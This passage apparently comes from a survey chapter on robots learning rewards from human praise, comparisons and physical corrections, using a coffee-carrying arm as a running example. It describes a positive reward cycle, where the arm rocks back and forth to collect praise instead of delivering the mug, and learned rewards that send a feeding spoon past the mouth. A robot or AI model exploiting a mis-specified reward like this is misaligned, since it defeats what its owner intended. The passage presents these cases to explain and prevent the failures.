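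Loftin and colleagues' program, SABL, takes the teacher's habit into account. It uses μ₊ for the probability that the teacher stays silent after an action they think correct, μ₋ for the same probability after an action they think wrong, and ε for the probability that they misjudge the action. Then

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For a teacher who relies on reward, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. If the program starts with even odds, one silence lowers the probability that the action was correct from 0.5 to 0.14. For a teacher who relies on punishment, with μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, the same silence raises it to 0.86.

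A version called I-SABL learns the teacher's habit during training, using situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the right action. In a study with 26 people who completed training, it learned the full task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a SABL program that ignored silence. When the researchers simulated a teacher who relied on reward but set SABL up for one who relied on punishment, it failed to learn in most runs.

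SABL also assumes that a trainer's feedback habit stays the same. The mug arm's owner praised the detour four times and the straight route once. With the reward-based settings above, SABL would judge the detour more likely wrong than right after the fifth silent run in a row. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. One of their participants described rewarding every correct response at first and only some later, so silence gradually stopped meaning "wrong".

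Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested Advise with 26 people who judged recorded moves in a small version of Pac-Man. The teachers were silent 30% of the time. Counting their silence as approval gave better results than counting it as criticism, even when the researchers told the teachers that Pac-Man would take it as criticism. This doesn't settle what the silence meant, because most of the recorded moves were reasonable, and a program that marked every move as good also did better than one that marked every move as bad.

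The people taught Advise better than a simulated teacher did. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and criticized moves that departed from it, while the people accepted several ways to win.

### When a robot collects praise

Many learning programs treat praise as something else again, a reward to accumulate over time. This can make a robot avoid finishing its task.

Suppose the arm is five steps from the far side of the desk. The owner says "good" for each step forward and nothing for a step back, and the run ends when the mug arrives. The program adds up the rewards but discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, a common way of making early rewards count for more. Going straight to the end earns

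1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.10

Moving one step forward and one step back forever earns

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The arm therefore does better by rocking back and forth than by delivering the coffee. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could prevent it by saying "bad", worth −1, after each backward step. Any penalty above 0.71 makes it better to go straight to the end from every point on the route. But many teachers respond to mistakes with silence, which would not prevent the cycle. TAMER avoids it by comparing only the next step forward, which has a predicted score near 1, with the next step back.

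An owner who praises every forward step makes a mistake only if the praise is meant as a reward for the learner to accumulate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested two hypotheses about what people mean by such feedback. The first is that teachers expect the learner to maximize its total reward, so they should avoid creating loops that the learner can repeat to collect more. The second is that teachers use feedback to comment on individual actions, so they can praise each good step without worrying about the total.

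*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* used a virtual animal-training task in which the reinforcement and communication hypotheses predict different feedback. People judged isolated actions in one experiment and taught a learner over time in another. Both experiments supported the communication hypothesis. The same group's later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compared the two hypotheses again and concluded that people use rewards and punishments to communicate rather than to reinforce.

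These findings are evidence against programs that simply add up praise, but they don't show which alternative is best. TAMER, Advise and COACH all treat feedback as a comment on behaviour, but each interprets it differently.

### What else people put into a reward

Teachers may also try to say things that none of these programs can interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people, whose experience with machine learning varied widely, to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put it in the oven. Participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object, but the program treated these rewards like any others.

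All but one participant taught the task successfully, but they used the rewards in unexpected ways. The instructions said that messages were feedback, yet 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie could not have done anything useful with it yet, so they must have meant "pick this up next", but the program credited the reward to what Sophie had just done.

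Participants also gave more praise than criticism, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. Most praised more than they criticized even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Some told the researchers that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have given up on criticism because it seemed to have no effect. Criticism changed the program's stored values immediately, but the change showed only when Sophie returned to the same situation.

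Participants increased their rewards per action over the first three quarters of the session, apparently because they had realized that the rewards were helping. A satisfied COACH teacher would instead give less feedback as training went on. In the Tetris experiment, most people had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the program could not improve further. How much feedback people give seems to depend partly on what they think it can still achieve.

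In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal proposed a separate guidance signal. Clicking on an object before Sophie acts restricts its next action to that object. They also had Sophie look at each object it was considering, so that a long pause would show uncertainty and invite help.

In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) adapted TAMER in a similar way for Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. Nexi announces its next movement aloud, and the teacher has one pair of buttons for judging what it has done and another for judging what it intends to do. With a setup like this, the owner of the mug arm could say "bad" before the coffee was above the laptop. The researchers had taught the physical Nexi to face a person and keep a set distance, but they had not yet compared teaching with and without the extra buttons.

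### When to use praise, and what to tell the teacher

Praise suits tasks where runs are short, mistakes do little harm and the teacher can recognize a good result but not demonstrate it. It explains reasons poorly, because "good" after a detour, like a push, can be interpreted in several ways. If the owner knows that the laptop is what matters, a spoken correction gives the robot more information. If neither route is clearly good or bad, comparing the two may be easier. Booth and colleagues add that people may grade a robot against behaviour that its body cannot produce, in which case more feedback will not help.

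The best instructions depend on how the program reads the signal.

| Program | What the teacher should know |
|---|---|
| TAMER | Give equally good actions equally strong praise. Stop when satisfied, because silence changes nothing. |
| Advise | Say whether the action was right, even if the robot has improved or got worse. Stronger praise has no extra effect. |
| COACH | Watch several runs first, then praise improvements and criticize lapses. Stop praising what has become routine. |
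| SABL | Use silence in the same way throughout. |

Instructions should also fit how people already teach. Cederborg and colleagues first let participants decide what silence meant. They then told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. That group's feedback became less useful, and on one of the two boards the average score fell from 413 to 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher. Telling the other half that silence would count against Pac-Man made almost no difference.

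Not everyone will follow the instructions either, as the rewards for Sophie's empty bowl showed. If a program cannot use guidance about the next action, its designer should either add a separate button for such guidance or make the robot show which past action it has linked to the praise.

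## Teaching by choosing between behaviours

An owner who can't decide whether a run deserves "good" or "bad" may still know which of two runs they prefer. They can choose without steering the arm or scoring its performance. Some programs also infer preferences when a person takes over from the robot, by assuming the person's actions were better than the ones they replaced.

### Choosing compared with rating

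Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, tested whether people teach better by choosing between behaviours than by giving scores. Thirty people with little experience of robots taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The robot always started from the same demonstration, in which the ball missed the cup.

One group gave each movement one to five stars. After every ten ratings, the program averaged the ten movements, giving more weight to higher-rated ones, and continued from that average. The other group saw two movements at a time, and the program used the one they preferred as the starting point for the next pair.

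| Source of feedback | Measure | Stars | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Movements until the first success | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| People | Share of movements that succeeded | 18% | 30% |
| Cameras | Movements until the first success | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Cameras | Share of movements that succeeded | 25% | 19% |

When people taught the robot by choosing between behaviours, it first succeeded significantly earlier and had a significantly higher success rate. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the robot, the workload or the ease of use.

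The choice program might have been the better learner, so the researchers ran both programs again, replacing people's feedback with camera measurements of how far the ball was from the cup. The star program then had the significantly higher success rate. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people were better at making choices than at giving stars. In interviews, many people who gave stars said they first gave five for a near miss but later only for a hit. Nobody who made choices reported changing strategy.

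The cameras supplied exact distances, however, while people had only five ratings available. The coarse scale may therefore explain part of the difference.

In this experiment, each choice changed one movement directly. For a choice made at one desk to affect what the mug arm does at another, the program needs to learn something more general, such as a reward function.

### From choices to a reward function

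Most programs assume that people usually choose the behaviour with the higher reward, and that they choose less consistently when the rewards are close. The logistic choice model, also called the Bradley–Terry model, expresses this as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two behaviours, and b measures how consistently the person chooses the one with the higher reward. If b is 0, they choose at random. With the new weights from the first example, the owner chooses the detour with probability 0.67 if b is 1, the same as for a demonstration, and with probability 0.97 if b is 5.

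The program knows the choices and has to work back to the reward:

1. It records which behaviour the person chose from each pair.
2. It tries a set of weights and calculates how probable they make all the recorded choices.
3. It adjusts the weights until that probability is as high as possible.
4. It trains or plans a policy that gets as much of the fitted reward as it can.

Suppose the owner compares the two routes ten times and picks the detour eight times. The program sets b to 1, keeps the weight on path length at −1, and estimates the weight on time above the laptop.

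| Laptop weight | Probability of choosing the detour | Probability of the ten recorded choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.0004 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.0044 |
| −0.84 | 0.80 | 0.0067 |
| −1.5 | 0.94 | 0.0024 |

The best fit is −0.84. With this weight, the arm will travel up to 1.7 metres further to avoid spending two seconds above the laptop. If the owner had picked the detour nine times instead of eight, the best fit would be −1.25 and the limit 2.5 metres. The owner was only indicating which route they liked, but the program also used the consistency of their choices to estimate how much the laptop matters. Ten choices out of ten would push the weight towards minus infinity, so programs limit the size of the weights or start with assumptions about which values are plausible.

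Real programs learn from choices between many pairs of behaviours, which helps them estimate the trade-offs more precisely. But few owners could predict the 1.7 metres from their answers.

### Which behaviours to compare

Suppose the program considers two hypotheses equally likely: the owner wants the mug kept away from the laptop, or the owner wants it kept low. It shows one path that is both low and far from the laptop, and another that is high and close to it. Each hypothesis predicts with probability 0.9 that the owner will choose the first path. The owner does, and the probability of the laptop hypothesis becomes

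(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The owner thinks the arm has learned to avoid the laptop, but the program's belief is still 50:50. Ten more questions of this kind would not change it. If a pile of books later forces the arm to choose between lifting the mug high and passing close to the laptop, the lesson will not help it decide.

A more useful question offers a choice between a high path far from the laptop and a low path close to it. The owner would choose the high path with probability 0.9 under the laptop hypothesis and 0.1 under the other. If the owner does choose it, the belief moves to 90:10 in favour of the laptop hypothesis.

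Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, compare two ways for a program to find useful questions. Volume removal looks for a question whose answer should rule out as many possible sets of weights as it can. For a choice between two paths, its score is

1 − P(first)² − P(second)²

where each P is the program's overall forecast of that answer. The score is highest when the forecast is 50:50. Information gain also takes into account how sure the person would be:

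H(answer) − average H(answer, if the weights were known)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer, and the second is high when the person would be guessing.

| Question | Probability of the first path under the two hypotheses | Volume removal | Information gain |
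|---|---|---|---|
| One path is better on both counts | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 bits |
| Each path is better on one count | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| The paths are identical | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly rejects the question in which one path is better on both counts, but it gives two identical paths the highest possible score. They score highly because nobody can predict which one the owner will pick, even though the answer would reveal nothing about the owner's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this happens for any set of weights and any number of options. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because its search usually stops at another question before it finds identical paths.

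Volume removal can still produce questions that are too hard for people to answer. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, volume removal will split the range, and people will have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

The researchers gave people 30 questions per task in random order, half from each method. Fifteen people judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and 12 judged a physical Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

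An "about equal" button also helps. In the version Bıyık and colleagues tested in simulation, a person who sees two identical paths presses it with probability 0.46 instead of making a random choice that looks like a preference. The program can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from each question's information gain, and stop asking when the penalty outweighs the gain for every remaining question.

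An estimate of information gain is only as accurate as its model of the person. If b is set too high, the program will predict that people notice differences they can't see.

### Asking about what earlier lessons missed

People often teach a robot in other ways before they choose between its behaviours. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider an arm that has learned to carry coffee from demonstrations. The teacher kept the mug away from the laptop but gave little thought to its distance from a person nearby. A standard program would treat both distances as deliberate, and would have to use its first questions to correct what it had wrongly inferred about the person.

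Their program first checks the demonstrations for features that the teacher handled inconsistently, and a language model identifies features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple. The program keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the person, and sets the weight for the apple close to zero. When the robot then chooses questions by information gain, it asks mostly about the person, the feature it is uncertain about. It can also tell the teacher which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it.

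In simulations, the corrected starting belief improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. Twelve people then answered ten questions per task, with and without the corrected belief and with and without the explanation. Each addition significantly improved what the robot learned, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

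The explanations have a drawback, though. If the owner thinks only about distance from the person, the program can't learn from their answers how to balance this against distance from the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but further answers made the learned behaviour worse. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature over the others. The human study gave the program a correct list of neglected features, but a program that wrongly put the laptop on this list would discard a lesson the owner had already taught.

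*CRED* (2026) chooses the scene as well as the paths that the person compares. For example, if no pair of paths on the current desk can separate two hypotheses about the reward, moving the laptop might allow a pair that can. In a user study with six questions per task, the rewards CRED learned on a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the correct rewards, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods.

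In both user studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should prioritise. This made it possible to measure success precisely, but an owner at home may not yet know what they want when the questions start.

A robot can also ask questions to show the teacher what it has learned, rather than to learn as much as possible from the answers.

### What a choice means

The logistic model predicts choices from rewards, but it leaves open which reward people have in mind when they watch a short clip. Most programs assume that people compare partial return, the reward that the robot collects during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which is how much worse the robot did than if it had acted as well as possible:

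regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

V is the most reward that the robot could still collect from that point. This formula applies when actions have predictable results.

Two one-second clips show the arm leaving the coffee machine. In the first, it moves 0.3 metres straight towards the laptop and stops at the edge, and the best way to finish from there is to go another metre around the laptop. In the second, it moves 0.4 metres along the detour and has 0.7 metres left. The best complete run has a reward of −1.1.

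| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best reward still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the laptop | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Along the detour | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0 |

The clip that heads for the laptop has the higher partial return, because the arm has travelled less and nothing bad has happened yet. An owner who can see where the arm is heading would probably choose the other clip. A program built on the assumption that owners choose by partial return would infer from that choice that longer movements are better.

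Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery van in a grid world. They taught people how many dollars each event was worth, then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. People's choices were affected by how promising the start and end of a clip were, even when the difference in partial return stayed the same.

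The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the actual choice was typically given a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. Both produced nearly optimal policies when given enough choices, but the regret model succeeded more often when there were fewer.

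Partial return can also fail because adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher partial return. Choices between such clips therefore can't show whether the reward is −1 or +1 per step. With −1, the robot finishes as soon as it can, but with +1 it does better by never finishing, much like the arm that rocks back and forth to collect praise.

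The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour when they see it, but an owner who doesn't know what the arm can do may not. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that if people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return, the "reward" it learns is actually an advantage, a measure of how each action compares with the best one available.

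Designers can avoid some of this confusion by showing complete runs that start in the same place. If actions have predictable results, the two models then make the same predictions. Matching starts and finishes also make the runs easier to compare, as in policy summaries, but complete runs take longer to watch.

People also tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Suppose the straight route has a one-in-100 chance of a spill, and the owner considers a spill as bad as 20 metres of extra path. On average, the risk is as bad as 0.2 metres of extra path, less than the 0.3 metres that the detour adds, so the arm should go straight. An owner who reacts as if the chance were one in 25 would choose the detour. A program that assumes people weigh probabilities accurately could explain this choice only by inferring that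 the owner considers a spill as bad as 30 metres or more of extra path.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that assumption with a psychological model of risk. In preliminary tests on robot navigation, the new model recovered the intended rewards much better than the old assumption did when the choices came from simulated people who gave too much weight to rare collisions. This advantage has not yet been tested with real people, who may not follow the same model.

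### When the reward follows the wrong feature

A program can learn the wrong reason for a person's choices even when they are perfectly consistent, just as Ngui and colleagues' models learned from corrections to avoid an area instead of the laptop. Suppose the laptop is on the right-hand side of the desk in every comparison, so the path the owner prefers always runs further left. "Keep left" explains the choices as well as "keep away from the laptop", and it will also predict the owner's next choices at this desk.

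This is causal confusion, in which the learned reward depends on something that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a known reward to generate 52,326 choices and trained a neural network to predict them. They then trained one policy on the network's reward and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

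| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's (spoon minus mouth), when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two rewards match until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past it and behind the person's head.

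In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so poor policy training did not cause the failures. The high accuracy on new pairs was misleading because they resembled the old ones, while training drove the robot towards behaviour that appeared in neither set. In the reaching task, for example, the arm folded up and spun.

A formula made these choices, so the experiment doesn't show how often human teachers encounter the problem. Even so, a program that predicts the mug arm owner's choices 97% of the time may have learned the wrong thing. More comparisons at the same desk may not help, but comparisons with the laptop in different places would. Tien and colleagues also recommend asking for feedback repeatedly during learning. An owner who sees the arm's new behaviour can reject a path over the laptop before it becomes a habit.

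### AI judges

Few owners would make thousands of comparisons, so researchers increasingly use AI models to make them. This works best when the question is whether the robot did its task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, on more than a million runs from 21 kinds of robot. They created comparisons automatically, without asking people for new judgments:

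- A successful run beats a failed run of the same task.
- A run that follows the instruction beats one that carries out a different task.
- A normal video beats a version in which part of the action plays backwards.

These comparisons taught the model to recognize failures. On robots and scenes outside its training data, its rankings of failed, partly successful and successful runs had a correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect. A version trained only to estimate progress reached 0.31. Training a physical robot arm with the full model's judgments raised the arm's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, during which people only had to reset the scene.

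AI judges also compare finished policies. *R2S-Eval* (2026) gives a vision-language model pairs of videos showing two policies on the same task from the same starting position. The model has to pick one, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns its choices into a ranking. *R2S-Eval* uses a model instead of human viewers because watching the videos takes people so much effort.

How well AI judges agree with people depends on the question. For *R³* (2026), three people and three AI models scored 100 written answers about robot scenes. The models agreed with the human majority on 90 to 93 answers, and the three people agreed with it on 94.7 on average, though they had a small advantage because their own scores counted towards the majority. But most of the questions were factual, and written answers are easier to score than a robot's movements.

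Judging movement can be harder. *PRIMT* (2025) compared AI choices between robot clips with those of human experts, and found that vision-language models were generally more accurate when the clips looked more different. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that an AI judge's scores often contradict its choices between the same behaviours, and that the choices agree with people more than the scores do. Like the people who taught Pepper, AI models seem better at comparing behaviours than at scoring them.

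An AI judge can also apply a preference that the owner has put into words. Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, showed models pictures of several possible paths and asked which best matched an instruction such as staying away from a lamp. The best model overall was right on 71.4% of the problems with mobile robots and 65.5% of those with robot arms. That model was more than a year old when the paper appeared, so current models may do much better.

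AI judges have taken over much of the work of judging whether a robot succeeded, but however accurate they become, what a particular owner wants still has to come from people. A video can show that the mug arrived safely, but it doesn't show how much extra time the owner would accept to keep the mug away from the laptop.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups people with similar preferences and learns one reward per group, so each person has to give fewer answers. An owner would then benefit from comparisons that others had made, but the arm would learn what the group prefers, which may not include the owner's more unusual wishes.

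## Teaching by pushing the robot or telling it what to change

An owner who judges or compares finished runs has to wait for the arm to finish, but a push takes effect at once. When the owner presses down on the moving arm, the mug it is carrying travels lower. If the robot treats the push as evidence about its reward function, its behavior stays changed after the owner lets go.

### From a push to new weights

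Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, introduced a way to do this, and Losey and colleagues later developed it further. It has four steps:

1. The program estimates the path the person wants. It bends the planned path where the person pushed and spreads the bend to the points on either side, like an elastic band with fixed ends.
2. It adds up each feature along the bent path and subtracts the total for the planned path.
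3. It changes each weight by a step size times this difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

As a formula, the third step is

new θ = old θ + α[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals and α is the step size. The formula rests on two assumptions: the person's path has a higher reward than the robot's, and the old weights are a reasonable starting point. The program therefore looks for the θ that maximizes

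θ · [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)] − |θ − old θ|² / 2α

The first term is how much higher the bent path scores than the plan. The second penalizes moving the weights far from their old values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update formula.

A harder push bends the path further and so changes the weights more, even if the person pushed hard only because the joint was stiff.

During the push, the arm yields like a spring but still pulls towards its planned path. Losey and colleagues keep this resistance because it lets people feel where the arm is heading and whether it needs another push.

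### One push, two possible lessons

Suppose the mug arm now scores its paths on two features, the height of the mug and its distance from the laptop. The weights are 0 for height and 0.5 for distance, so the arm ignores height and earns reward for staying away from the laptop.

The owner thinks the arm is carrying the mug too high and pushes it down. The push also moves the mug towards the laptop by accident. Compared with the plan, the bent path has 3 units less height and 1 unit less distance, a difference of (−3, −1). With a step size of 0.2, the new weights are

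height: 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6

distance: 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3

Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning. Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, assumes that the person meant to change a single feature and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Here, height changed most, so the new weights are −0.6 and 0.5.

The table shows how each set of weights scores the paths on the desk where the owner pushed the arm, and two paths on another desk.

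| Path | Height, distance | Old weights | All-at-once | One-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First desk, as planned | 5, 3 | 1.5 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| First desk, as pushed | 2, 2 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Second desk, path A | 2, 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Second desk, path B | 3, 2.5 | 1.25 | −1.05 | −0.55 |

On the first desk, both rules make the arm prefer the lower path, so the owner sees the same successful correction. On the second desk, the all-at-once arm takes path A, near the laptop, while the one-at-a-time arm takes path B, as it would have before the push. With all-at-once learning, the owner's correction to the arm's height also made it carry the coffee closer to the keyboard on the second desk, which the owner could not have predicted from what they saw on the first.

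The two arms differ in how much higher they will go to stay away from the laptop. Path B is 1 unit higher than path A and 1.5 units further from the laptop. The one-at-a-time arm will go 1 unit higher if that takes it at least 1.2 units further from the laptop, but the all-at-once arm will do so only for at least 2 units. If the owner made the same mistake in three pushes, the all-at-once weight on distance would fall to −0.1, so that arm would earn reward for approaching the laptop.

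One-at-a-time learning has weaknesses too. If the owner wanted the mug both lower and closer, the program would learn only one of those preferences from the push. Which weight it updates also depends on the units of measurement. If the unit of distance were ten times smaller, the same push would produce a difference of −10 in distance, and the program would update the wrong weight. Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling the features so that they are equally sensitive.

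### What happened when people pushed a real arm

Losey and colleagues first tested whether learning from pushes helps. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Each person used an arm that learned from their pushes and a conventional arm that yielded to pushes but then returned to its plan.

People pushed the learning arm with significantly less force and for less time, and it performed the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the conventional arm. But they did not find it more predictable, rating it 4.7 compared with 4.9 for the conventional arm. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode".

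A second study compared the two update rules. Twelve people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm carrying a cup. The cup's height was wrong in both tasks, and in one of them its angle was wrong too. The researchers told the participants how each rule worked and which one the arm was using.

| What the researchers measured | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
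| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle under the final weights | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup height under the final weights | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

One-at-a-time learning did better when people had more to correct. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately. Participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes with it, though they did not rate their teaching as more successful.

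Overall, the two rules did not differ significantly in how well the arm carried out the run in progress, although the effect varied between tasks. As in the worked example, the runs could look similar to people even though the arm was learning different weights. Participants had two advantages that an owner at home would lack. The study had only three features, all easy to understand, and the researchers showed participants the path to aim for.

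### When the robot lacks the right feature

Both rules assume that the robot already represents what the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The arm has no feature for distance from people, but the push also happens to bring it closer to the table, so it learns to stay near the table.

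One-at-a-time learning cannot prevent this, because it picks whichever of its existing features the push changed most. To avoid the problem, a program has to allow for the possibility that none of its features explains the push.

Bobu and colleagues detect this by measuring wasted effort. Their program takes the changes that the push caused in the known features and calculates the gentlest push that would have caused the same changes. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else. The program's measure of confidence is

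β = k / [2(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest sufficient push, and k is the number of directions the person can push in. The real system measures the turning forces at seven joints, but this example uses two directions. Suppose the only feature the robot knows is height above the table.

| Push | Downward force | Sideways force | Gentlest sufficient push | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
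| Mostly down | 2 | 0.5 | 2 down | 4 |
| Mostly sideways | 2 | 10 | 2 down | 0.01 |

Both pushes lower the arm equally, but the second includes a large sideways force that height cannot explain. The program uses β to estimate the probability that the correction concerned a known feature, and it makes a smaller update when this probability is low. If it were certain that the push concerned something else, it would not change the weights.

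The researchers recorded pushes from 12 people and found that β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person wanted to correct. Another 12 people then taught a robot arm by pushing it. When the arm lacked the relevant feature, the cautious program kept its path significantly closer to the desired one than a program that learned from every push. When the arm had the feature, the two programs performed equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the cautious program, but did not think it understood the task better.

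Their judgment makes sense, because the cautious program avoids learning the wrong lesson but still doesn't learn the right one. To the owner, an arm that yields and then returns to its old path looks much like a conventional arm that cannot learn. The owner may push harder unless the robot reports that it did not understand.

The method can also miss the problem when the wrong features explain a push fairly well, because the robot may attribute the mismatch to human clumsiness. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which extended the method to demonstrations. The problem is more likely to be missed as the robot gains features, because it has more ways to explain each push. More varied corrections could eventually expose the error, since no wrong explanation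 is likely to fit them all.

Having a feature for laptops may not be enough either. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) points out that a feature may fail to generalize to a new arrangement of objects, and then the robot will again explain the correction with the wrong feature.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a gap in its features can ask for help. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot updates its weights as usual when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise asks the person to teach it a new feature.

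*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach "near the laptop", the owner would start with the arm above the laptop and move it away, repeating this several times in different directions. A neural network then learns a measure of the feature that falls along each movement. In experiments with a physical arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data and generalized better than learning the whole reward function from demonstrations.

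Guiding the arm still leaves it unclear what the feature depends on. Ngui and colleagues showed that movements away from a laptop with a cup beside it taught their models to avoid an area of the desk. In their proposed remedy, FERRET, the robot replays the same path while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the path becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot's movements cannot explain the correction, because they have not changed.

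With these edits, one of Ngui and colleagues' models learned to avoid the laptop itself. Two others also learned from them but avoided too wide an area. People could also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the cup's contents matter, which they cannot show by pushing the robot. The researchers have not yet tested whether people would know when to move the arm and when to move the laptop.

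The timing of a correction offers another clue. If the owner lets the arm lift the mug and intervenes only as it nears the laptop, the height is probably not the problem. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, using 876 corrections from 120 people. For one set of comparisons, they assumed that people preferred the corrected path to the one it replaced. For another, they assumed that people's opinion of the robot's behaviour had been falling before the correction, either from the start or after an early peak.

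Comparing the corrected path with the original was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the moments before a correction helped predict corrections. Combining the two worked well for each task, even with people whose corrections the program had not seen in training. But the timing of a correction can also mislead, since an owner who looks up late will push late.

A robot can also ask about a feature in words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that the teacher handled inconsistently, as in their work on comparisons, but here the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations instead of choices. In a study with a physical arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour.

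### Editing the robot's features with words

An instruction such as "Keep the mug away from my laptop" names the feature that a push leaves unclear, but a program still has to determine how widely the instruction applies and how to turn it into movement.

FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses a language model to add, widen and remove features, as in the earlier example of coffee and electronics. The model also writes the code that measures each new feature.

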